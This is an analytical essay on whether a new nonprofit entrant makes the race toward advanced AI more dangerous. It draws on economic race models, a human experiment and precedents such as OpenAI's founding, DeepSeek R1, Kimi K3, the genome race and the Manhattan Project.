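Enmity raises the danger because a team that hates losing will take bigger risks to avoid it. Knowledge also raises the danger, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would win, while a team that doesn't know where it stands would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain. At half enmity, however, teams that know only their own capability do worse than teams that know everyone's.

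This simple model assumes that each team chooses once, only the winner's safety matters, and every team has the same chance of being the best. A poorly funded newcomer has a smaller chance. If it comes fourth, Δ and the predicted outcome stay the same.

A nonprofit's enmity might also be lower than a company's. If the limit Δ / *e* applies to each follower separately, a nonprofit with an enmity of 0.25 that is 0.1 behind allows the leader a safety level of up to 0.4. A company with an enmity of 1 would have to be 0.4 behind to allow the same level. So a nonprofit that would be content to lose can stay close without adding much danger, but only if the leader believes that it would be content to lose.

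### Close followers and distant ones

In the economics paper *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors studied firms competing for a single patent. If a follower has no way to jump ahead, even a small deficit can make it give up, because the leader can match any extra effort it makes. The leader can then reduce its own effort. If the follower can leapfrog, for instance because the leader sees its effort only after a delay, both firms work hard while they are close together.

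In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and co-authors found a related pattern in the patents of British companies. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell. They argued that closely matched firms innovate to pull ahead of each other, while a firm far behind expects less profit from catching up when competition is fierce.

Both works suggest that a distant follower barely affects the leader, while a close one makes it compete harder. But in an ordinary market, harder competition is mostly good for the public, and neither work includes a catastrophe that would hit everyone. An AI company can also make a lot of money in second place, unlike the losers of a patent race, who get nothing.

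A nonprofit differs from the followers in these models because losing money may not force it out of the race. A company that fell too far behind would stop paying for new AI systems. A donor might keep a nonprofit going for years, and if the nonprofit was close enough to threaten the leader, the leader could never slow down.

Copying may make this worse. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competitors are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar, and a follower that replicates the leader's methods will almost necessarily have similar technology. They also find the opposite problem, in which firms hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments and too few enter. A nonprofit that replicates from well behind is waiting in a similar way, so it is unlikely to make others move faster.

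### Whether a fourth laboratory makes things worse

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) concludes that the second competitor's entry creates the danger and that later entrants reduce it. In its model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Loosening restrictions makes the technology stronger, but loosening them past an unknown point causes a catastrophe. Whether that happens depends on the least restricted technology. A player's chance of winning depends on how strong its technology is compared with everyone else's.

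In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the most reckless player determines how strict that level can be. A player gains nothing by being stricter than the rest, because the others already create the danger and extra restriction would only reduce its own chance of winning. A nonprofit therefore could not make this race safer by setting an example.

Extra players help because each gains less from taking a risk to become stronger, but still has as much to lose from a catastrophe. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, becoming 1 per cent stronger raises a player's chance by 0.25 percentage points when there are two equal players, but by only 0.19 when there are four.

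The result depends on how much the most reckless player wants to win. Under Polborn's necessary condition for an equilibrium, a third player makes matters worse only if the most reckless player values winning more than it fears catastrophe, and a fourth does so only if the most reckless player values winning more than five times as much as it fears catastrophe. An executive who thought losing the race was about as bad as extinction might fit that description, but most people wouldn't.

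A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a different conclusion from different assumptions in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

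A simpler contest than theirs shows why this can happen. If a lone developer speeds up by 1 per cent, its chance of winning doesn't change. If one of two equal developers does so, its chance rises by about 0.5 per cent of its previous value. The rise is about 0.67 per cent with three equal developers and 0.75 per cent with four. So extra competitors increase the proportional gain from speed, even though the gain in percentage points shrinks. The proportional gain matters most to a developer that cares about little except the prize, while Polborn's players also want to survive if they lose.

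Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A donor might therefore do some good by giving computation to the safety teams of a few existing developers, though nobody knows whether the real race is above or below the critical number.

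### The same question with numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect. Its model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to use to make models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a laboratory that arrives later is less likely to win the commercial prize.

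A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle. For *N* equal laboratories the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later), κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The first term grows with *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all of them. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

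| Laboratories | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, not predictions. Gan took the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's judgment and chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. When he starts from 25 per cent instead, a common rule still makes the race much safer, but the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

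The fourth laboratory in the table also has as much compute as each of the others, which even the largest nonprofit budget could not buy. The model also divides a fixed amount of danger among the laboratories, however many there are. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount, the prize gives laboratories the strongest incentive to race when there are three of them, and a weaker one when there are four. Adding a fourth may therefore make them slow down a little, although total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated.

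### A cautious entrant

A newcomer that commits to caution might have a different effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some circumstances. UChicago Harris describes such an entrant as a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, and says it could encourage private competitors to be more careful too. A firm already in the race can have a similar effect if it convincingly commits to moving slowly.

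Rivals have two plausible reasons to slow down in response to a slow, careful competitor. They need less speed to have the same chance of winning. They also have less to fear from losing to it, because it is less likely to cause a catastrophe that would harm them too.

In Gan's model the response is weaker, and rivals may speed up instead. When one of *N* equally placed laboratories slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each will have without it. The threshold is three times for three laboratories and eight times for four, so restraint is less likely to spread in a crowded race. Larger cuts do slow the others in his three-laboratory case. If one laboratory almost stops its capability research, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about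 a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

That case involves an existing racer slowing down, but a nonprofit would first have to join the race. A rough comparison of two of Gan's results suggests that a careful newcomer makes things slightly worse. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, and 57 per cent when there is also a third that has almost stopped. Much of this increase comes from Gan's assumption that each laboratory counts half of the danger it creates when there are two laboratories, but only a third when there are three, so the comparison is more a warning about entry than an estimate of its effect.

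Rivals would slow down only if they believed the nonprofit would stay cautious. That is easier to believe because it has no shareholders demanding speed. But a government project can have its caution written into law, and OpenAI's history makes any charity's promise harder to trust.

Rivals would also need to think the nonprofit could win. With $100 million a year it has almost no chance, so its caution gives them no reason to change what they do. The same is largely true with $1 billion. With $10 billion it might be close enough to influence them, particularly if a leader had a setback.

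A nonprofit's effect on the race also depends on where its resources come from, because the fragmentation result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues applies to a fixed pool of resources. Chips are scarce, and a nonprofit has to bid for them, whereas a government can decide where a country's chips go. If the nonprofit rents chips that a racing company would otherwise have used, and uses them for safety work, the race has less compute. If its money leads chipmakers to build more, or if it trains engineers who then join its rivals, it adds resources to the race.

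### Believing oneself safer

A careful organisation usually joins a race because it believes somebody worse will win otherwise. Tan (2026) shows in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* how strongly this belief can push a developer to go first. In his model, two players compete and the winner takes everything. Deploying the AI costs *I* and succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the winner gains *V*. If it fails, both players lose *D*.

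When the players are equally safe, *D* does not affect the choice between leading and following, because a player that waits faces the same probability of the same catastrophe when its rival deploys. Going first is therefore the better choice whenever *V* exceeds *I* / *p*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

If a player thinks it is safer than its rival, *D* comes back in:

gain from going first = *p*_self × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*p*_self − *p*_rival)

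Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 50, and the player believes it has an 80 per cent chance of success.

| Who decides, and on what basis | Lowest prize at which it deploys |
|---|---|
| A racer that thinks its rival is equally safe | 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 |
| A racer that gives its rival only a 70 per cent chance of success | (10 − 50 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 6.25 |
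| A developer with no rival | (10 + 0.2 × 50) / 0.8 = 25 |
| A planner who counts both players' losses | (10 + 2 × 0.2 × 50) / 0.8 = 37.5 |

A racer that believes it has a ten-point advantage needs only half the prize to justify deploying. Given that belief, the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to hurry. If it put the loss from a catastrophe at 100, it would need no prize at all, and would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it just to stop the rival from deploying first.

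This reasoning can be sound. If the rival is certain to deploy and is ten points less safe, going first lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten points. But the argument depends heavily on whether the rival would deploy regardless. RAND modelled the choice to accelerate as a trade-off between coming first and the risks, and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing itself makes opponents more likely to race. If a nonprofit's entry convinces a hesitant rival to deploy, the nonprofit can't assume that the rival would have deployed anyway.

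Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of coming first. He replies that their players choose before the race starts, while his are already in it. A nonprofit still deciding whether to join may be more like their players than his.

A developer's belief that it is safer than its rival can also be mistaken, and both developers are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose each would really succeed 75 per cent of the time, but thinks its own chance is 80 per cent and its rival's 70. Both will deploy at 6.25, whereas with accurate beliefs they would have waited for about 13.3. Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their part in the race by claiming to be safer than the alternatives, as Tan notes, but at most one of them can be the safest.

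Organisations also decide for themselves whether to join a race. If ten groups consider joining and each slightly misjudges its own safety, those that join will tend to be the ones that overestimated their safety most. Bostrom and colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

A developer can also lose its safety advantage by rushing to deploy first. In Tan's model, the chance of success is 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research pays off. If a developer with an 80 per cent chance of success cuts its research time by a quarter, its chance falls to 70 per cent. If it has to do this to beat the rival, its AI may be no safer than the rival's would have been.

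A nonprofit should therefore want confirmation from outside evaluators that its methods are safer, and good evidence that the rival would deploy anyway. It should also be willing to stop competing if a rival turns out to be safer, much as OpenAI promised in its Charter.

Sharing the prize would give every racer less reason to go first. A windfall clause is a company's promise to share extraordinary profits, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies it with a race model like Armstrong's. With the numbers above, Tan's formula implies that if the loser were sure of a third of the prize, a racer would wait for 37.5, as the planner would. But the winner has to keep the promise. A nonprofit could easily make one, but its promise would have no effect if a company won.

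### Publishing what one learns

A nonprofit that publishes everything in the hope of calming the race could make it more dangerous. Scott Alexander argued this in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), after OpenAI announced that it would share its work. If everyone can build the same dangerous system at the same time, careful developers have no head start in which to make it safe, and those who skipped the safety work may switch it on first. Bostrom made a similar point in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Sharing capability research could make the final stage of the race closer, so that a leader could not pause without risking its lead. He thought sharing safety methods was much more clearly good.

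Gan appears to reach the opposite conclusion. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, they all share one frontier, and none can improve its chance of winning the prize by working faster. Each laboratory's research also moves the whole frontier and the danger that goes with it, so each has to count all of that danger. In the three-laboratory case, research falls to 0.06 per cent of compute, the same as under a common rule.

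All three agree that sharing removes the leader's advantage, but they disagree about what the other competitors will do then. Gan assumes that all laboratories fear catastrophe equally and do the same safety work. Alexander was worried about people who don't, and a shared discovery reaches them too. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same publications. He gives every laboratory an equal chance of winning once methods are public, although in practice the one with the most chips might still win by using those methods at a larger scale.

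Partial or late sharing doesn't have the same effect. In Gan's example, each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 8 per cent. A laboratory that publishes six months late therefore keeps a 57 per cent advantage in the odds and still has a good reason to hurry. So does a laboratory that publishes some findings and hides others.

A follower can publish only part of what the leader knows. Suppose a nonprofit reproduces a leader's unpublished method and explains it to everyone. Other followers move closer to the leader, who keeps its newer discoveries secret and now has less time to spend on safety. The lead is shorter, but the prize for winning the race remains. If the nonprofit publishes two years late, when every serious competitor already knows the method, researchers still get something to study, and the publication changes neither the lead nor the prize.

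Publishing safety research is more promising, even if it makes developers feel free to speed up. When Gan makes safety research 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept to the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent, so about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

It is less clear whether developers should reveal how capable their models are. In Armstrong's model, hiding everyone's capabilities makes the race safest. According to Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would let a developer with a clear lead stop worrying and work on safety, but that a follower who saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring would help most early in a race, when nobody is close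 to finishing.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

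The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent behaved no more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate measure of willingness to take risks did not predict who would choose unsafe development.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, which would fit the fear that a close race makes the loser reckless. The evidence is weak because the researchers found this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and its strength depends on the analysis. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent in an analysis that accounted for the player's first move (*p* = 0.048). Without the first move, the effect was smaller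 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). It also disappeared among players who had just chosen unsafe development.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe move as after a safe one. If developers behave similarly, a newcomer's caution or carelessness could spread to the others, provided they were paying attention to the newcomer.

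The experiment can't show what an additional competitor does, because there were always two players. Also, a reckless player could hurt only themselves, while the main worry about advanced AI is that one developer's mistake would hurt everyone.

### When a careful newcomer helps

Suppose that only the winner's care matters. A newcomer has a probability *w* of winning, and its AI would be *g* percentage points more likely to be safe than the one it displaces. Its presence also lowers every developer's chance of building a safe AI by *h* points, because leads are shorter and everyone hurries. The newcomer helps if

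*w* × *g* > *h*

If a newcomer has a 5 per cent chance of winning and would be 20 percentage points safer than its rivals, joining is worthwhile only if it lowers everyone else's safety by less than one point. In Gan's example, a fourth equal laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe by about six points. If that laboratory wins a quarter of the time, it would have to be at least 24 points safer than its rivals to offset the increase. The comparison is loose, because in Gan's model any laboratory can cause the catastrophe, not only the winner, but it shows how large a safety advantage a strong newcomer might need.

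The harm *h* will be small if other developers are already closer to the leader, and if the newcomer would join any agreement to slow down. It will be smaller still if the newcomer takes chips and staff from careless competitors and publishes safety research without revealing the leaders' secrets. It could even be negative if rivals believed the newcomer was cautious and slowed down in response. Joining does the most harm when the newcomer becomes the leader's nearest rival, brings new resources into the race and is wrong to think it is safer.

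A nonprofit with $100 million or $1 billion a year would probably be too far behind to add much danger. It would also be too far behind to win, so any good it did would have to come from its research or its example. With $10 billion a year, both the danger it added and the good it could do by winning could be large, and the case for joining would depend much more on whether it really was safer than its competitors.

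## What new competitors have done to real races

Rivals often release something soon after a new competitor appears, but that doesn't prove the newcomer made them hurry. Models and products take months to prepare, so a rival that releases one within two weeks must have done most of the work beforehand. To estimate a newcomer's effect, we need to know what its rivals were already planning. The best evidence is a plan that a rival announced before the newcomer arrived. Executives' later statements are less reliable, but sometimes they are the only evidence available.

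### OpenAI's entry

OpenAI is the obvious precedent, because it started in December 2015 as a well-funded nonprofit behind DeepMind in the race. Benjamin Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) argues that competition from OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work before doing anything risky. Once it had a credible rival, each team might see the other hurrying, trust itself more than the other, and release a system before it had finished checking it. OpenAI also published its results, which helped developers who might care less about safety than either team.

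This argument applies only if the two laboratories were working on techniques that could lead to superintelligence, and Hoffman thought they probably weren't. If they weren't, he thought OpenAI did a different kind of harm by drawing money and attention away from long-term safety research. The funder Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI the largest grant it had ever made, in return for a seat on the board. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined.

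Some readers replied that OpenAI protected the world from a monopoly, since a company or government with sole control of advanced AI might use it to dominate everyone else. Others expected the real race to be between secret American and Chinese government projects, which would continue with or without OpenAI. One answer was that every extra competitor still makes a settlement harder to negotiate. A reader who knew people at OpenAI said it was less open than its name suggested, but that Gym and Universe, its free tools for training AI agents, had probably sped up the field slightly.

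DeepMind's next steps support only part of Hoffman's argument. Within seven months of OpenAI publishing GPT-3 in 2020, DeepMind had a better model, so OpenAI clearly influenced what DeepMind worked on. But DeepMind then waited many months to reveal it, partly to delay wide access, so the lab doesn't seem to have abandoned caution.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" the following month. Managers moved staff onto AI products until a conference in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. The Decoder reported that Google wanted, within months, to add generative AI to all its major services with more than a billion users. One AI team was asked in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023).

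At least some of the work behind Google's AI plans for 2023 was older than ChatGPT. According to a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald, the company planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The plans included a third version of AI Test Kitchen, an existing app for trying out prototypes. Google had already offered a chatbot called LaMDA to a small number of people.

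Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He said the chatbot still had a lot of problems when ChatGPT came out. Pichai has some reason to make Google sound nearly ready, so the delay could have been longer. Google announced the chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and an early advertisement for it contained a factual error about a space telescope.

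The effect on safety is less clear. Google planned to prioritize accuracy and safety in the search chatbot but set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to limit hate and toxicity rather than prevent them. We would expect this from a company in a hurry, but Google might have set the same bar without ChatGPT.

ChatGPT may have affected investment more than release dates. In a forum discussion that Akash started, one participant argued that ChatGPT gave investors a compelling reason to invest heavily in AI, and mentioned a Peking University professor who had urged China to go all in. A forum comment is weak evidence, but Pichai's "few months" covers only one product and leaves out any extra money ChatGPT brought into the field.

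By this time OpenAI was no longer an ordinary nonprofit. It had a capped-profit company and Microsoft's money. It was also ahead of Google in chatbots, so the ChatGPT case is better evidence about overtaking a leader than about following one. The roles reversed three years later, when Google's Gemini 3 led Altman to declare a code red of his own. He moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising, so some of OpenAI's response was a change in priorities and not necessarily an increase in total effort.

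### How companies responded to DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek was a follower when it released its open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on many tests. It cost $2.19 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $60 for o1. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips.

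The table lists what American companies did next and what we know about their earlier plans.

| Date in 2025 | Action | Earlier plans |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | OpenAI and partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | The press had reported a project of this name in March 2024 |
| 24 January | Meta planned $60–65 billion of capital spending | Meta had told investors in October to expect significant growth |
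| 31 January | OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model | OpenAI had announced it in December for about the end of January |
| 4–6 February | Alphabet planned about $75 billion of capital spending and Amazon about $100 billion | Both were already increasing their spending quickly |
| 6 February | OpenAI showed users more of o3-mini's reasoning | OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning, and Altman credited R1 with changing its mind |
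| 5 August | OpenAI released two open-weight models | Altman announced the plan in March, after R1 |

R1 probably influenced prices and openness more than it influenced how fast the leaders advanced. Three days after R1 came out, Altman promised free users access to o3-mini, which OpenAI had already planned to release. It cost $4.40 per million output tokens, 63 per cent less than the small reasoning model it replaced. OpenAI's move towards open-weight models also came after R1. By Altman's account, R1 did cause some acceleration. He said on 27 January that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but not by how much.

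A new competitor did not always make OpenAI release sooner. Newsio (2025) reported that Altman indefinitely delayed the release of OpenAI's planned open-weight model over safety concerns just as Moonshot brought out Kimi K2 in July. The delay lasted less than a month.

The American government's first response was mostly defensive. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call, and several states and agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April the government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then lifted the restriction in July. The previous administration had already considered restricting the H20, so R1 may have hastened the restriction rather than prompted it.

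### The reaction to Kimi K3

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as level with models that had been at the American frontier only weeks earlier. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of one kind of programming. Its lower price added to the alarm, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $50 for Fable 5, according to Entrepreneur's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 Raises Stakes in China’s Open-Weight AI Race*.

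American technology shares fell, as they had after R1, but some of the largest losses were at other companies trying to catch up. By midday on 17 July, Zhipu's shares had fallen 21.9 per cent and MiniMax's 13.8 per cent. A nonprofit that released a strong, cheap model might take more users from other open-weight developers than from the leaders.

There is little sign that K3 made the leading companies cut prices. One analyst in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* thought the reaction was overhyped because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was still better and cheaper. It is also hard to find releases that clearly came earlier because of K3. In August, a month after K3 came out, the leading developers were in the partial slowdown that Siegler described, so a strong follower did not prevent it.

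The American government mostly tried to slow the follower. Besides accusing Moonshot of distillation, it considered putting the company on a trade blacklist, AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported. The Commerce Department also began investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. The Insider reported that China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and promised countermeasures if China's interests suffered.

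Much of this campaign was under way before K3. The State Department had ordered a worldwide effort against distillation in April, three months earlier. Transformer drew attention to two bills, one to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power and another to require location checks on advanced chips. Both bills were older than K3, although their supporters could now point to the model as a new example.

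K3 also changed the argument over open-weight models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes a dispute about banning Chinese ones. One person quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) thought American companies were lobbying against open weights because they feared the competition. The policy commentator Dean Ball gave a different reason, which was that anyone can download such a model, so its national security risks become too great as it gets more capable. That reason would also apply to an American nonprofit. If the nonprofit published the weights of a model near the frontier, it might provoke the kind of restrictions that K3 did, even if no one accused it of theft.

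### How leaders create followers

R1 and K3 came from followers, but the leaders had already shown them what was possible. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, described the race before it widened. Google Brain and DeepMind had more money and staff than OpenAI, but Branwen thought they didn't share its belief that simple methods would become far more capable with enough computation. OpenAI was betting on that belief, as a start-up would.

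If such a bet succeeds, it shows rivals that the approach works. GPT-3 did this, and rivals could then use their larger budgets to copy it. A leader that races to keep others from getting advanced AI may therefore bring them closer to it. DeepMind's quick response fits this account well, but Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3, so knowing that the approach worked was not enough for every rival to copy it quickly.

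A follower usually reveals less to rivals than the leader did, because they already know that the leader succeeded. But it can still draw in more followers if it explains what the leader has hidden. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret. DeepSeek then published a working method with its R1 model, and within days the AI company Hugging Face had begun an open project to reproduce R1. A nonprofit that did the same would also show governments and donors that a smaller organisation could get near the frontier, which might persuade some of them to fund other attempts.

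### If we don't, somebody else will

People who work on advanced AI often defend it by saying that someone else would build it if they didn't. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that this was one of the developers' motives (openparliament.ca). The argument holds only if another organisation would hire the same or equally good staff, the money would go to similar work, and others would find the same ideas at about the same time.

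Skilled staff do seem to continue their work elsewhere. Researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which became one of the leaders within a few years. Funding is less certain to move. OpenAI's early donors wanted an alternative to DeepMind, so without OpenAI, much of their $137 million might never have reached another AI developer. Cottier guessed that others were only about six months from GPT-3's discoveries, which is similar to the few months Pichai gave for a chatbot.

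But small accelerations can add up. If a laboratory brings three discoveries forward by six months each, and each discovery depends on the one before it, the last could arrive a year and a half early. The total gain would be smaller if rivals were working on the later discoveries in parallel.

The chance that another organisation would do the same work also changes over time. In 2015 few people would pay for an attempt to build advanced AI, so an organisation that stayed out might have left a gap. In 2026 several companies spend tens of billions of dollars on it. A newcomer would probably speed up the field less than OpenAI did, but its models would also make less difference, because others would soon release something similar.

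The argument therefore weakens the cases for and against entering equally. Suppose that, ignoring what others would have done, an organisation's work would bring advanced AI forward by six months and lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. The table shows its counterfactual effect if others would have done some of the same work.

| Share others would have done anyway | Speed added | Reduction in risk |
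|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2 points |
| 80% of everything | 1.2 months | 0.4 points |
| 90% of the capability work, 30% of the safety work | 0.6 months | 1.4 points |

In the second row, both the harm and the good shrink by four-fifths, so replacement can't turn a bad decision into a good one. The third row is much better because the organisation does safety work that others would have neglected. But it would do even better to drop the capability work, unless the safety work depended on it.

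The belief that somebody else will build advanced AI can also be self-fulfilling, because if every developer holds it, none has a reason to stop. Krueger thinks developers are wrong to assume a halt is impossible, because governments could restrict the supply of chips to everyone.

### The race for the human genome

The race to sequence the human genome is a more encouraging precedent, because a rich charity joined with governments to keep a private company from controlling the result. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was scheduled to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later called Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million.

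The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, responded within days by adding £110 million to its Sanger Centre's funding, so that the centre could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. The project then moved its timetable up twice.

| Date | Target for a draft | Target for a finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 2005 |
| September 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
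| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Celera probably caused much of this change, since the first revision came only four months after its announcement. But two of the public project's leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had already proposed a faster, rougher draft in the mid-1990s. Both sides also benefited from new sequencing machines, which Celera's parent company was selling to the public laboratories.

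Celera and the public project announced their drafts of the human genome together at the White House. The public laboratories had agreed in 1996 to release new sequence data within a day, without restrictions. Celera sold subscriptions to its database and limited what other researchers could do with the data, but could itself use everything the public project released. Celera lost its control over each gene when the public project sequenced that gene too, and the project had sequenced them all by 2003.

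The economist Heidi Williams measured the effects of that temporary control in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). She compared about 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes already in the public domain, and tracked what happened to Celera's genes once they became public. Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent, and work on those genes did not quickly catch up after the restrictions ended.

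She compares what happened with what would have happened if the genes had been public from the start. This doesn't show that Celera did harm overall, because without Celera the public project might have sequenced those genes later. The result may also depend on the kind of restriction, because in 2019 Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had no important effect on later research.

The genome race is good evidence that a charity's money can keep knowledge public and that a private competitor can speed up a public project. It is much weaker evidence about advanced AI. Nobody expected a hurried genome sequence to cause a catastrophe, so finishing sooner was almost entirely good. The public side also started first and had a budget of about $3 billion, roughly ten times what Celera planned to spend. Finally, the race ended once the human genome was public, whereas a nonprofit that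 published today's best AI model would have to publish a better one in a few months.

### Racing against an opponent who isn't

Sometimes a group joins a race to stop a dangerous opponent who isn't racing. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two such cases from the history of nuclear weapons.

The physicist Leó Szilárd kept the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for six years because he feared its consequences. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act before Hitler got a bomb. Roosevelt approved a full programme in October 1941. In June 1942 the Nazis decided against a full programme because they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading scientist,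 also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

The Americans carried on and had a bomb by July 1945. Belfield thinks it plausible that they brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because spending 0.4 per cent of national income on them in one year would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The American project also created a follower, the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years later with the help of extensive espionage.

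The second case began in November 1957, when the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned of a "missile gap". American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks and didn't join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961, when the United States had about forty such missiles, a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four.

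Belfield estimates that the mistaken fear brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years. Five years is probably too high for their development, since the United States was already testing one in June 1957, months before the report, but it is more plausible for the number of missiles. The ten-year figure for the bomb is also a guess about what would have happened without the Manhattan Project.

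Szilárd's decision was also more reasonable than it looks now. He couldn't have known in 1939 what the Nazis would decide three years later, and a Nazi bomb would have been terrible. Intelligence can also underestimate an opponent, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build its first bomb. Belfield concludes that finding out whether the opponent is racing is worth a lot, not that every such race is a mistake.

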